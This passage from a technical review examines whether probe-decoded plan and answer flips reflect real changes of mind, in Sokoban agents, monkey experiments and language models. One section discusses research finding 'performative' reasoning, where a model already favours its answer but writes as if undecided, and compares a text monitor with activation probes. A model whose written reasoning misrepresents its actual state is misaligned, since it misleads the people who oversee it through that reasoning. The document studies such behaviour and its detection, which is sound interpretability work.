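Probes on different layers may disagree because the layers differ. In a DRC, a change of plan that starts in the first layer can reach the third in the same tick, but one that starts in the third can't affect the first until the next tick. Counting only simultaneous flips would discard some of these changes.

Random errors should make each probe flip first about equally often. In the invented example, suppose that B flips later in all five of the pairs that don't coincide. If both orders were equally likely, this would happen one time in 32. A consistent lag is a sign that something passes from one layer to the other, though it could be a disturbance rather than a plan.

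A biased probe can also produce a lag. If B slightly favours "right", its readout will flip late when the plan changes from "right" to "down" and early for the reverse change, even if both layers change together. This kind of bias therefore can't explain a lag in both directions. The researcher also needs probes trained for every tick, since misreadings of intermediate ticks could differ between layers.

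Language models have a related lag, between layers instead of ticks. Lu and colleagues replaced the state at one layer with the state from a similar sentence and measured at which layer a correct state helped the answer most. That layer was within two layers of the probe's most accurate layer in two base models, but ten layers after it in two models trained to follow instructions. A probe can therefore detect information well before the layer where that information most affects the answer, so a gap between the two layers doesn't mean the probe is wrong.

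Comparing layers can also help to interpret the mistaken routes that Bush and colleagues saw in some layers' Sokoban maps. These routes could be probe errors or options the network was considering. If one appears in a single layer and then spreads to the others, probe error is less likely. If it disappears without spreading, either explanation remains possible, but the agent had probably not given up its original plan.

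## Checking decoded retractions against behaviour and interventions

Two probes can give the same wrong result because both read the network's state. Researchers can get stronger evidence by stopping the planning to see what the agent does, and by editing the state to see whether its actions change. Neuroscientists have used such checks on monkeys that seem to change their minds before they move, and these studies are the best-tested parallel to retraction in a network.

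### Free and forced choices in monkeys

In *Dynamics of neural population responses in prefrontal cortex indicate changes of mind on single trials* (2014), Kiani, Cueva and colleagues decoded monkeys' upcoming choices moment by moment. On some trials, the predicted choice reversed before the monkey answered. These reversals followed the same statistical patterns as changes of mind seen in behaviour. But the researchers decoded the recordings afterwards, so they couldn't interrupt a monkey just before a reversal to find out what it would have chosen.

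In *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) recorded from two brain areas that prepare and produce arm movements. Two monkeys, J and N, saw two targets among barriers on a screen and waited up to a second for a cue to reach for one. A barrier blocked one target in forced choices, while in free choices both targets were open and earned the same reward.

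The researchers trained a linear decoder only on forced choices, then applied it to free ones. This avoids much of the label problem, because a monkey with only one open target probably plans the same reach throughout the wait. Shortly before the movement, the decoder was right on 99% of forced choices for monkey J and 94% for monkey N. On free choices it was right 96% and 88% of the time in the larger datasets, and 80% in two smaller ones.

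A trial counted as a change of mind only if the decoded choice crossed from one side to the other. The decoded value also had to be at least ten times as typical of forced left choices as of forced right ones at one moment, and at least ten times as typical of forced right choices as of forced left ones at another. A value that hovered around zero couldn't meet these conditions. The table shows how often trials met them.

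| What happened during the wait | Trials with a decoded change of mind |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, no barrier moved | 2% |
| Free choice, no barrier moved | 13% |
| The blocked target opened, but the monkey chose the other | 5% |
| The blocked target opened and the monkey chose it | 40% |
| The harder target became easy, but the monkey chose the other | 12% |
| The harder target became easy and the monkey chose it | 41% |

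The forced choices give a baseline false-alarm rate for a fixed plan. If false alarms were equally common on free choices and the decoder caught every real change, the monkeys changed their plans on (0.13 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = 11% of free-choice trials, and about six in seven detected changes were real. The decoder was less accurate on free choices, so it may have produced more false alarms there, but the false-alarm rate would have to be more than six times as high to explain the whole difference.

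The decoder also missed many changes. When a monkey chose a target that had just opened, it had presumably first planned to reach for the other one, but the decoder detected a reversal on only 40% of these trials. Kaufman and colleagues suspect that many of the missed changes occurred in the last 200 milliseconds before the movement, which they did not decode.

Two further checks used behaviour. The monkeys couldn't predict when the cue would come, so trials with short waits showed what they would do if planning ended early. The decoder's accuracy levelled off 200 to 250 milliseconds after the targets appeared, which suggests that its readouts on longer trials were reliable from then on. In the second check, a barrier blocked one target at about the moment of the cue. Monkey J started its reach 68 milliseconds later if the decoded plan was for the blocked target. Monkey N's delay was 24 milliseconds,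 which was not statistically significant.

### The reviewers' objections

The journal published the reviewers' concerns with the reply from Kaufman and colleagues. The most direct objection was that the reversals might be measurement error. The paper then had five datasets, and in two of them the difference between free and forced choices was not statistically significant. The researchers added two more datasets. Reversals were more common on free choices than on forced ones in all seven, and the difference was significant in five.

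The reviewers also doubted that the choices were free. In one dataset, monkey J went left 92% of the time when both targets were easy to reach and never when both were hard, so it might have learned a response to each display. Kaufman and colleagues replied that the same display could lead to different reaches, and that the monkeys sometimes switched targets mid-reach. The reviewers' objection matters less for the study of retraction, because a monkey can also abandon a learned plan.

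A more serious problem for interpreting reversals as retractions is that activity might follow a fixed course after every display, which would decode as one choice and then another. The reviewers noticed that, in the examples they saw, leftward reaches almost always began with a "right" readout. According to the reply, only one of the seven datasets had this pattern. The decoder's output also tended to be "left" before the targets appeared, but across the datasets the reversals favoured neither direction. These answers make a simple bias unlikely, but they don't show what the monkey would have done before any particular reversal.

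### Stopping at a chosen decoder value

Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, decoded choices quickly enough to interrupt them. Two monkeys, H and F, judged whether a field of dots was moving left or right and answered by reaching for a target. A linear decoder read the last 50 to 100 milliseconds of activity and updated its answer every 10 milliseconds. Its output D was the logarithm of the odds:

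D = ln [P(right) / P(left)]

The sign of D gives the predicted choice, and the predicted probability of that choice is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−|D|))

This is 73% when |D| is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

In the first experiment, the researchers set a boundary for |D| at a value from 0.5 to 5. When |D| reached the boundary, the computer removed the dots and the monkey had to answer at once. If the decoder tracked the monkey's current preference, the monkey should choose the predicted target 73% of the time at a boundary of 1 and 95% at a boundary of 3. The observed rates differed from these predictions by an average of 1.7 percentage points for monkey H and 1.9 for monkey F.

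Predictions became steadily worse when the researchers used activity from more than 100 milliseconds before the stop. Adding D's value on the individual trial improved predictions by more than 10 percentage points over a model that used only the dots' motion and the average D for similar trials. The rapid changes in D therefore carried information about what the monkey would do at that moment.

In the second experiment, the researchers looked for changes of mind. D had to change sign, keep a stable sign for a minimum time, and reach a minimum size. Once an event met these criteria, the dots disappeared and the monkey answered. The researchers detected 985 events in monkey H and 1,727 in monkey F.

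Each stop tests only the preference after the change, because the monkey can't also respond at the moment before it. The evidence for the earlier preference comes from the first experiment, in which similar values of D predicted choices well.

On these trials, predicted and observed choice rates differed by an average of 3.8 percentage points for monkey F and 9.3 points for monkey H, which chose the predicted target less often than expected. Peixoto and colleagues suggest that the path D had taken still influenced monkey H's decision. Alternatively, selecting trials with a reversal may also select trials on which the decoder was wrong, as can happen with any probe that is calibrated only on average.

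A simple model shows how many false events this would take. Suppose that the decoder predicts a choice with probability p, that the monkey makes it with probability o, and that in a fraction x of events the monkey still holds the old preference just as strongly. Then

o = (1 − x)p + x(1 − p), so x = (p − o) / (2p − 1)

If p were 90%, a shortfall of 9.3 points would mean x was about 12%. Even then, most of the events in monkey H would be real.

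The events also matched three patterns found in earlier studies. They were less common when the dots' motion was strong, more common early in a trial, and more likely to lead to the right answer than the wrong one. The decoder had learned only from choices at the ends of trials, so these patterns did not come from its training.

The regularities are weaker evidence than the stopped choices because probe instability could partly reproduce them. D is probably closer to zero early in a trial and when motion is weak, so a small disturbance is more likely to reverse its sign. A false reversal away from the correct answer would count as a correction, since the researchers sorted events by whether the monkey earned its reward. But the monkey would then often choose against the final readout, which was uncommon in the stopped choices.

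A third experiment tested commitment by slightly strengthening the dots' motion in one direction for 200 milliseconds when D reached a boundary. These pulses moved D less, and changed fewer choices, when |D| was already large or the trial had lasted longer. Small disturbances before a flip could similarly test whether a network's old plan was firm or wavering.

Studies of rats suggest that the result can depend on which brain region the decoder reads. *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions* counted a reversal only if the decoded preference stayed on one side, then on the other, for at least 50 milliseconds each. Such reversals were common in the anterior dorsal striatum and rare in the frontal orienting fields. Yet Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022), in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, did find reversals there,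 in a task where the evidence itself could change during a trial. A model fitted only to the rats' behaviour could account for these reversals, so the evidence for them doesn't come from a decoder alone.

### Stopping a network before and after a flip

A network allows a better stopping test than a monkey does, because a researcher can save its state and act from it more than once. The same run can therefore supply an action from before the flip and another from after it. For a DRC, the procedure would be:

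1. Run the network with thinking steps and find a flip between the ends of two neighbouring steps.
2. Start the level again, stop the thinking at the earlier step, and let the agent act.
3. Do the same for the later step.
4. Compare the first push of the box concerned in the two runs.
5. Repeat the test at matching times in episodes where the readout didn't flip.

In the table, "old" is the push that the probe decoded before the flip and "new" is the push it decoded afterwards.

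| Push when stopped before the flip | Push when stopped after it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old | New | The network changed its plan |
| Old | Old | Only the readout changed |
| New | New | The plan was already "new", and the first readout was wrong or late |
| New | Old | The probe misread both states |

The matched episodes in step 5 can show which retractions the probe misses. If the agent's push changes in 4% of pairs without a flip, the network probably changed its plan in those pairs while the readout stayed the same.

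The blocked corridor example at the start of this report passes a coarse version of this test, because the agent pushes the box right with no thinking steps and down after five. These two stopping points are several steps apart, so they show that the plan changed but not that it changed at the same tick as the readout.

Researchers could also copy Peixoto and colleagues' first experiment by stopping the network when the probe's confidence first reaches 60%, 70% and so on. The agent's next push would show how well that confidence matches the current plan, whereas the usual labels show how well it predicts the final plan.

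The agent may have to walk to the box before pushing it. The network keeps computing during the walk and might abandon the old plan before the agent can carry it out. The test works best when the agent already stands next to the box and can make either push without a long detour. Otherwise, the researcher could hold the plan's activations fixed until the push, but this adds an intervention to a purely behavioural test.

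### What an unchanged action shows

If the agent makes the same push before and after a flip, the flip probably did not reflect a change in the plan for that push. The inference is much weaker when the researcher compares only the agent's next move, because two plans may begin with the same three steps to the left and differ only when the agent reaches the box. A change to a push 20 moves ahead may not affect the next move.

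An agent's top choice can also stay the same when its plan weakens. If the probability of moving right falls from 95% to 55%, the agent still moves right, although the old plan may have become much weaker. Recording the probabilities of all four moves would reveal the drop. By the definition used here, however, the network has not retracted the push while the plan for it still guides the agent.

A changed action is not conclusive either, because the agent may turn to another box and postpone the first push without abandoning it. Following the episode until the first box moves can show whether the push was postponed or abandoned, provided that the network doesn't change its plan again before then.

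Kaufman and colleagues found that when a second target opened at the last moment and the monkey ignored it, the monkey sometimes started its reach late. The decoded choice stayed the same throughout these slow trials. The researchers interpret the delay as hesitation to carry out a plan that the monkey still held. In a network, a pause or a pacing loop would likewise be poor evidence of a retraction.

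Sometimes there is no action to compare with the decoded plan. Kaufman and colleagues had trials in which barriers blocked both targets. In one dataset, the decoded choice often swung strongly from side to side on these trials, but the researchers left the trials out of the paper because no reach could confirm the readouts. Sokoban boards without an agent have the same problem.

### Steering the Sokoban network

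Interventions test whether a decoded representation affects behaviour. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally chose the short one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the state at squares on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long route. The routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs.

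For comparison, the researchers made the same edits with random weights of similar size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
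| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained weights worked much better in every layer, so the directions the probes learned do affect the agent's plans. But random weights also worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the network abandon it. For the agent's route in the third layer, the five sets of random weights had an average success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one set succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. A single random direction is therefore a poor control, since its success rate may be far from the average.

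In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tested edits on difficult standard levels instead of specially designed ones. Let h be the state and w the probe's weights for the desired direction. They made the smallest edit that raises the score w · h to at least a chosen value α:

h′ = h + w · max(0, α − w · h) / |w|²

They also set the scores of the other classes to zero. The average effect is the share of edits that produced the intended action. The best-case effect counts a success if any of three alternatives worked without an obvious deadlock (a push that makes the level unsolvable). The last column, which is not from the study, gives the best-case rate that three independent attempts would produce.

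| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect | Three independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 87% |
| Direction of agent steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% | 20% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% | 16% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 13% |

The researchers introduced the best-case measure because the network seemed to resist interventions that would lead to a deadlock. Extra attempts alone could account for most of the rise, though the researchers' explanation may also be true. The average effect is the fairer measure of what a single edit can do. The probe for the next box also shows the risk of relying on accuracy, since it had an F1 of 74.2% but intervening with it changed the agent's action only 5.5% of the time.

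In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's channels directly and counted a success if the agent made any of the alternative moves they tried. Editing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing the two groups of channels that hold only the next move succeeded 98.9% and 99.7% of the time. These two groups come after the plan in the computation, so editing them can change the agent's move while leaving the plan intact, which means a high success rate does not by itself show that an edit changed a plan.

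The experiment described earlier removed the weights through which two equally good routes compete. This identified the mechanism that chose between them, but only in one level built for the purpose.

All these experiments show that a representation can steer the agent's behaviour. A particular flip in a probe's output could still be either a retracted plan or the result of an unstable probe.

### Testing a single flip

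The pruning experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closest to testing individual events. Their edits often prevented a sudden fall in a plan's activation. However, they selected the falls from the channels rather than from a probe's flips, and they counted an edit as successful if the activation stayed high, whether or not the agent's moves changed. The tests proposed below aim to connect a flip to the agent's action.

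The first is to restore the earlier readout after a flip. Let d be the difference between the probe's weights for the old and new answers, and let m₁ and m₂ be the margins before and after the flip. The edit

g′ = g₂ + d · (m₁ − m₂) / |d|²

changes the later state g₂ only along d and returns the margin to m₁. If the agent would have made the new push without the edit but makes the old one with it, the edit has reversed the change in its behaviour.

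The earlier example with two activations shows a weakness in this test. In that example, p encoded the plan, q was unrelated to it, and the margin for "right" over "down" was 2p + q. Before the flip, p was 0.3 and q was 0.2.

| What caused the flip | State after the flip | Push without an edit | State restored along d | Push after restoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only q fell | p = 0.3, q = −0.8 | Right | p = 0.7, q = −0.6 | Right |
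| The plan changed | p = −0.5, q = 0.2 | Down | p = 0.14, q = 0.52 | Right |

After both edits, the agent pushes to the right, so the two cases can be distinguished only by comparing them with the unedited run. In the first case, the edit also more than doubles the strength of a plan that the network never lost.

The reverse edit can be more misleading. Suppose only q caused the flip, and a researcher tries to reproduce it by moving the earlier state along d until the margin is −0.2. This changes p to −0.1 and q to 0, so the agent now pushes down. The researcher might conclude that the original flip changed the plan, when only the edit did.

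Copying activations from one moment to another avoids this problem. A researcher could copy only the path channels from before the flip into the state after it, then copy only the other channels in a separate run. If the network had retracted the old push, copying the path channels should bring it back, and copying the other channels should leave the new push in place. If probe instability caused the flip, the agent would make the old push in every run, but copying the other channels should return the readout to its earlier value.

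Both kinds of edit need a control of equal size in an unrelated direction. For the edit along d, the researcher can use a vector perpendicular to d with the same length, |m₁ − m₂| / |d|, which leaves the margin unchanged. The results with random weights in Bush and colleagues' levels show why the researcher should try many such vectors. It would also help to take some of them from real changes in the network's state at other moments, because the state may hardly ever move in a random direction.

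Suppose that restoring the old readout brings back the old effect on behaviour after 70% of flips, while control edits do so after 30%. The disturbance caused by any edit could then explain nearly half of the successes. It is much less likely to explain them if the controls succeed after only 2% of flips.

### Path channels as a second measurement

The path channels can also be used to check a retraction without any edit. If a readout changes from "right" to "down" because the network changed its plan, activation in the channels for rightward pushes should fall at that square, and activation in those for downward pushes may rise. If activation in the path channels does not change, probe instability is more likely.

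For a linear probe that reads these channels, the check can be exact. The change in the margin is a sum over channels, so it splits into two parts:

Δm = (sum of d_c · Δg_c over path channels) + (sum of d_c · Δg_c over other channels)

Suppose the margin falls from 0.8 to −0.4. If the path channels contribute −0.9 and the others −0.3, the path channels alone would have caused the flip. If the contributions are reversed, the path channels alone would have left the margin positive. A researcher could report the share of flips that the path channels alone can cause.

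Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed the same network in 2025 that they had probed in 2024, so researchers already have both probes and labelled channels for it. But an LSTM layer has two sets of activations, the hidden state and the cell state, and the path channels belong to the hidden state, while the 2024 probes read both. Some of the margin's change could therefore come from cell-state activations, which have no labels. Bush and colleagues' probes read only the cell state of a different network, where a researcher would first have to identify the path channels.

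This should be possible, since Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels in four other networks they trained separately. Their automatic method looks for channels that predict future moves. Compared with their manual labels, it had an F1 of 73.7% for the box and agent channels, so its results still need checking by hand. It also uses the agent's eventual moves, so it doesn't fully avoid the label problem.

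A path channel can fall without a retraction if the planned push moves from long-term to short-term channels, so the researcher has to consider both. It can also fall because the agent has carried out the push. Many channels are offset from the board, so a probe that reads a single position may combine information about several squares. The researcher should correct for these offsets before deciding which push changed.

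The earlier erasure test showed that the division between path channels and the rest is also imperfect, but the path channels' greater effect isn't just due to their number. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 path channels still cut the share of levels solved by 41.3%, about four times as much as erasing all 37 other channels.

### Edits that create unnatural states

An edit can change the agent's behaviour by damaging the network. In the 2024 experiments, a large α could make the agent act randomly, while a small one often had no effect. Taufeeque and colleagues chose the α that worked best for each probe, so their figures do not measure the effect of an edit of typical size.

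Even a moderate edit can produce a state that the network would never reach by itself. If a researcher changes "right" to "down" at one square, the neighbouring squares still hold the rest of the old route. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that this conflict made some of their edits fail, and it may also have helped the network return to a better plan after they edited it. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the representation has no effect, because the network may have used the information at the other squares to repair the plan.

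Changing the weights can cause similar problems. On a 40-by-40 level where paths normally faded, multiplying the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2 helped the network reach a solution. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed rapidly and at random. A probe's output would probably flip often in the network scaled by 1.4, but we would learn little from those flips about how the original network revises its plans.

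Letting the network recompute part of the state can limit the damage. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel's memory, they set only its previous value to zero, then calculated its new value from the current board and the other channels. This removed what the channel had stored while keeping its activations closer to those that occurred in training. Copying activations between neighbouring ticks of the same run also uses values the network produced, although those values may not have occurred together before.

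Changing the input is an even gentler intervention. Peixoto and colleagues kept their motion pulses weak so that the monkeys wouldn't change how they made decisions. Moving a wall in Sokoban also lets the network compute its own response. But changing the input tests how the network reacts to new information, and can't show whether an earlier flip in the decoded plan under a constant input was a retraction.

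A researcher can check for damage with sham edits, which copy activations between two neighbouring moments when neither the readout nor the push changes. If these edits often alter the agent's moves, the copying itself is disruptive. The researcher can also repeat the real edit at several strengths and watch the plans for other boxes. If a small edit changes only the intended push, it has probably acted on the plan for that push. If the effect appears only when the agent also starts to move at random or abandons its other routes, the result is weak evidence about the flip.

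## Reported changes of mind in language models

Several papers from 2026 report that language models change their minds while they work on a question. The researchers decode an answer instead of a plan. An answer is simpler because it has only one part, the model doesn't carry it out bit by bit, and a researcher can ask for it at any moment. Execution, extension and postponement therefore can't cause a flip in the decoded answer. A retraction requires only that the model would have given one answer if stopped earlier, and would give a different one, or none, if stopped later.

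These cases test the methods for detecting retraction more directly than they test planning. Evidence that a model dropped option B for option C would not show that it can drop a route made of many dependent moves.

### A looped model that reverses its answer

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, one of the looped language models mentioned earlier. Two layers process the question, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly on its own output, and two final layers turn the result into word probabilities. Cui and Ye ran the block for 30 steps and passed the state after every step through the final layers. If h_i is the state after step i and C stands for the final layers, the readout is

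p_i = softmax(C(h_i))

The researchers wrote 260 four-choice questions and ran each one with 25 random orderings of the options. One question was what starfish are, given that they aren't fish. The model first favoured "fish" and later "echinoderm", the correct answer.

Cui and Ye counted a run as backtracking if one answer ranked first for at least three steps in a row, a different answer later did the same, and that second answer was also the final one. When the wrong options were plausible, 32% of runs met this definition. Accuracy was 34% higher in these runs than in the others, and Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate.

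The 34% seems more likely to be a relative difference than a difference in percentage points, though the paper doesn't specify which. The new answer was right in 52% of reversals, and it was by definition the final answer, so accuracy in these cases was about 52%. A gap of 34 points would put accuracy in the remaining cases at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A relative difference would put it at about 39%.

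Neither version shows that revising made the model more accurate, because the cases with reversals may have had easier questions. A better test would compare the accuracy of the answers before and after the reversal in the same cases. Cui and Ye decoded every step, so they had the data for this comparison, but they don't report it.

### What the model's own output layers rule out

Using the model's own output layers avoids the error of a fitted probe. It also avoids the label problem, because no classifier was trained on the final answers. Huginn's output layers had also learned to read states from many depths. Each readout is what the model would have output if it had stopped at that step, so every step serves as a stopping test.

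It is still doubtful whether the model was committed to the first answer. The definition requires an answer to be the most probable option but sets no minimum probability, and Cui and Ye describe the early phase as one in which probability is spread roughly evenly over the options. If the probabilities are 27%, 25%, 24% and 24% for three steps, the first option counts as the model's answer. A later shift of two or three points could then count as a "reversal", even though a slight disturbance would have put a different option ahead from the start.

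The three-step rule gives limited protection against false starts, because a persistence rule removes few of them when neighbouring readouts are strongly correlated. *Looped Latent Attention* (2026) found that Huginn's successive steps converge towards a fixed point, each changing less than the last. As the changes shrink, even a tiny lead can last for three steps.

A minimum margin would help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, used one to find when the model Qwen3-4B settles on "yes" or "no" in simple arithmetic tasks. Their measure is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers:

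δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The model counts as committed once the margin |δ| is at least 2 (88% confidence), the favoured answer matches the final one, and the preference doesn't flip again before the answer appears. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer could be read in the text. Because the definition excludes later flips, it misses commitments the model made and then dropped. A study of reversals could apply the same margin to both the old answer and the new one.

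### Chance figures and a missing baseline

Cui and Ye also examined which answers the model abandoned. They ranked the three wrong options by how close each was in meaning to the question.

| Abandoned answer | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Most similar wrong option | 72% |
| Second most similar | 22% |
| Least similar | 6% |

They compare the 72% with a chance rate of 25%, for four options. But the table lists only three options, all wrong, and their shares add up to 100%, so the chance rate should be one in three. Either the model never abandoned a correct answer, or those cases are missing from the table. The 72% is still more than twice the corrected rate. If every abandoned answer was wrong, the 52% of reversals that ended on the correct answer should also be compared with one in three, because three options remained.

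However, the 72% may reflect which wrong answers the model tends to favour early, not which ones it tends to reject. If the most similar wrong option also makes up 72% of all wrong answers that lead early, the model drops it no more readily than the others. Counting the wrong answers that led early and stayed ahead to the end would show whether this is the case.

The paper gives no baseline for chance reversals either. Suppose that in some runs an arbitrary option leads for three steps before the model settles, and the final answer doesn't depend on it. With four equally likely options, the early leader and the final answer would differ in three-quarters of these runs, so chance alone would produce a reversal rate of 32% if about 43% of all runs had an arbitrary early leader. The preference for similar options shows that the early leaders weren't entirely arbitrary, but some could have been.

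Cui and Ye's experiment included two versions of the questions that could serve as baselines, an easy one with obviously unrelated wrong options and one with no correct option. When there was no correct option, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 steps, so any reversals there would show how often the definition is met without a correct answer to find. Cui and Ye do not report reversal rates for either version. They use the easy version to show that the model adapts its search to the difficulty, but their figures conflict. According to the abstract, easy options shorten exploration by 54%, but in the results, the harder version takes 54% more steps, which would make the easy version only 35% shorter.

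Random starts would provide another baseline. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), Huginn's repeated block starts from random noise and receives the processed question at every step, though Cui and Ye's equations leave out the noise. A researcher could run each question from 50 random starts with the options in a fixed order. If "fish" leads early and loses later from nearly every start, the reversal comes from how the model processes that question. If the early leader varies from start to start, the model probably never held it as an answer.

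The 25 orderings could serve a similar purpose, but Cui and Ye averaged their results over the orderings and don't say whether they identified reversals in single runs or in the averages. An average could show a reversal that didn't occur in any single run.

Other studies suggest that Huginn can keep an answer stable, but that its early outputs are often provisional. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, the answer "Tokyo" to a question about the country famous for sushi became readable by the second or third step and stayed readable through all 16. Testing many such questions would show how often the readout changes when the answer doesn't. *LoopSkim* (2026) found that Huginn's readouts after a few steps match its full-depth output less often than the related Raven models' do. Early and late answers can therefore really differ, but this doesn't show how settled the early ones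 were.

### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They asked whether remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" accompany real changes in the answer a model favours. Their main models were DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests general knowledge, and GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions. They compared three ways to predict a model's final answer from part of its reasoning:

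- An attention probe combines the activations of all tokens so far and outputs a probability for each of the four options.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning short and makes the model choose an option at once.
- A monitor, which is a second language model, reads the text so far and predicts the answer, or says that it can't tell.

On the general-knowledge questions, the probe and forced answering often predicted the answer long before the monitor did. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning that follows "performative", because the model already favours its final answer but keeps writing as if undecided. On the science questions, all three methods improved more gradually, and at similar rates for DeepSeek-R1.

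Forced answering is the closest of the three to a stopping test. It makes the model answer without the remaining reasoning. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the model were instead allowed to continue, and always chose its most likely next word, it would reproduce its original text and reach the same answer. But forced answering also puts the model in an unusual situation. In two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that these models may have answered from whatever they were calculating at that moment.

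One of their controls is weaker than it looks. They trained an identical probe on random labels and found that it predicted the final answer 28% of the time, close to chance, compared with 88% for the real probe. They conclude that the real probe reads out information instead of computing it. But random labels for one set of questions contain no information about the answers to new ones, so even a probe that could solve the questions itself would have scored near chance. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by giving each word the same random label in training and testing.

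### "Almost exclusively"

The monitor also labelled backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations in the text, which Boppana and colleagues call inflections. They classed a response as highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or above throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions, 215 of 522 responses qualified.

| Model | Inflections per step, highly confident responses | Inflections per step, other responses |
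|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.053 | 0.096 |

Inflections were about twice as common in the less confident responses, at 0.045 per step (a paragraph of reasoning) against 0.020 in the highly confident ones. These rates don't support the abstract's much stronger claim that inflections occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts", since the probe's answer never changed in the highly confident responses.

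DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 0.038 inflections per step, so about 28% of its steps must have been in highly confident responses. Those responses therefore contained an estimated 15% of its inflections. The less confident responses contained the other 85%, but they also contained 72% of the steps.

The less confident group can also include responses without large shifts. A response in which the probe's confidence in one answer rose steadily from 60% to 95% would belong to it, although the answer never flipped. Question difficulty could also produce the whole pattern, because a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and lead the model to write "wait" more often, even if the two aren't connected at any particular moment.

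### Mixed results on timing

Boppana and colleagues tested whether an inflection followed a probe shift within ten steps, defining a probe shift as a 20-point change in the probability of the top answer between two neighbouring steps. They also ran the test in the other direction.

For DeepSeek-R1 on general-knowledge questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift in the probe's confidence as in windows without one. This relationship disappeared on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, inflections also seemed to come before shifts, which would be consistent with the model changing its answer because of what it had just written. Changing the window or the size of the shift altered these patterns substantially, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't consistently capture the relationship. They limit their claim to whole questions. *Reasoning Theater*,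 a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, also states that single inflections do not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence.

The chosen settings make the test's results hard to interpret as evidence of retraction. A change from 50% to 70% for the same answer counts as a shift, but a flip from 51% for B to 51% for C doesn't. The ten-step window is also wide. For GPT-OSS on general-knowledge questions, 35% of windows without a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 59% of windows after a shift.

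One published example resembles a retraction. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python code outputs. It first reasoned about Python 2, and the probe gave option B a probability of about 90%. At step 38, the model began to consider how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to option C. Boppana and colleagues chose this example to illustrate genuine reasoning, so it shows that the text and the probe can change together, but not how often they do.

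### How pooling affects flips

An attention probe has a further source of instability, because it averages over a growing text. In simplified form, its input after t tokens is

z_t = Σ α_i h_i, where α_i = exp(a_i) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

Both sums run over the tokens so far, where h_i is the activation of token i and a_i is the score that the probe gives it. In these models, the activations of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the average can change only because new tokens join it and reduce the weight of the old ones.

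Suppose that 100 tokens with a score of 0 favour option B, and every later token favours C equally strongly. If the new tokens also score 0, the probe needs 100 of them to reach a tie. If the first new token scores 5, its weight is e⁵, or about 148 times that of an old token, and the readout flips at once. The time of a flip therefore depends on the probe's learned scores as well as on the model. The readout could flip late, or it could flip when the model's answer hasn't changed because the probe weights one token heavily.

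Pooling was necessary because linear probes on single tokens were right only 32% of the time. But forced answering is the better measure of when a change happens, because it doesn't average over earlier tokens, which delays the pooled probe's response. Boppana and colleagues compare how often the two methods correctly predict the final answer at each stage. They don't report whether both methods flip at the same step, which would be a more direct check on the probe's flips.

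In a related check on their forecasting model, Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the prompt or added a distraction in 1,792 cases, then compared the change in the probe's output with the change in the forecast. The sizes of these changes had a rank correlation of 0.565, compared with 0.215 between changes in the written reasoning and changes in the forecast. A probe's output can therefore track changes in behaviour better than the written reasoning does. However, these changes were between different prompts, so the check did not directly test flips, which occur within one run.

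### Latent steps that a model can do without

Decoded changes matter less if the steps in which they occur don't affect the answer. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether they do in Coconut, which replaces written reasoning with latent thoughts. Some researchers had proposed that such a model keeps several candidate solutions in superposition, meaning in one state, and chooses among them later.

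Rizvi-Martel and colleagues removed the latent thoughts and measured which of two answers the model preferred in a task about chains of categories. In four language models they had fine-tuned with Coconut's method, accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer also dominated the readouts from the first latent step. This agrees with Aswal and colleagues' result for Coconut on a similar task. The models seem to find the answer while reading the question and then copy it forward.

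Small models trained from scratch behaved differently.

| Layers | Accuracy with latent thoughts | Accuracy without them | Points lost |
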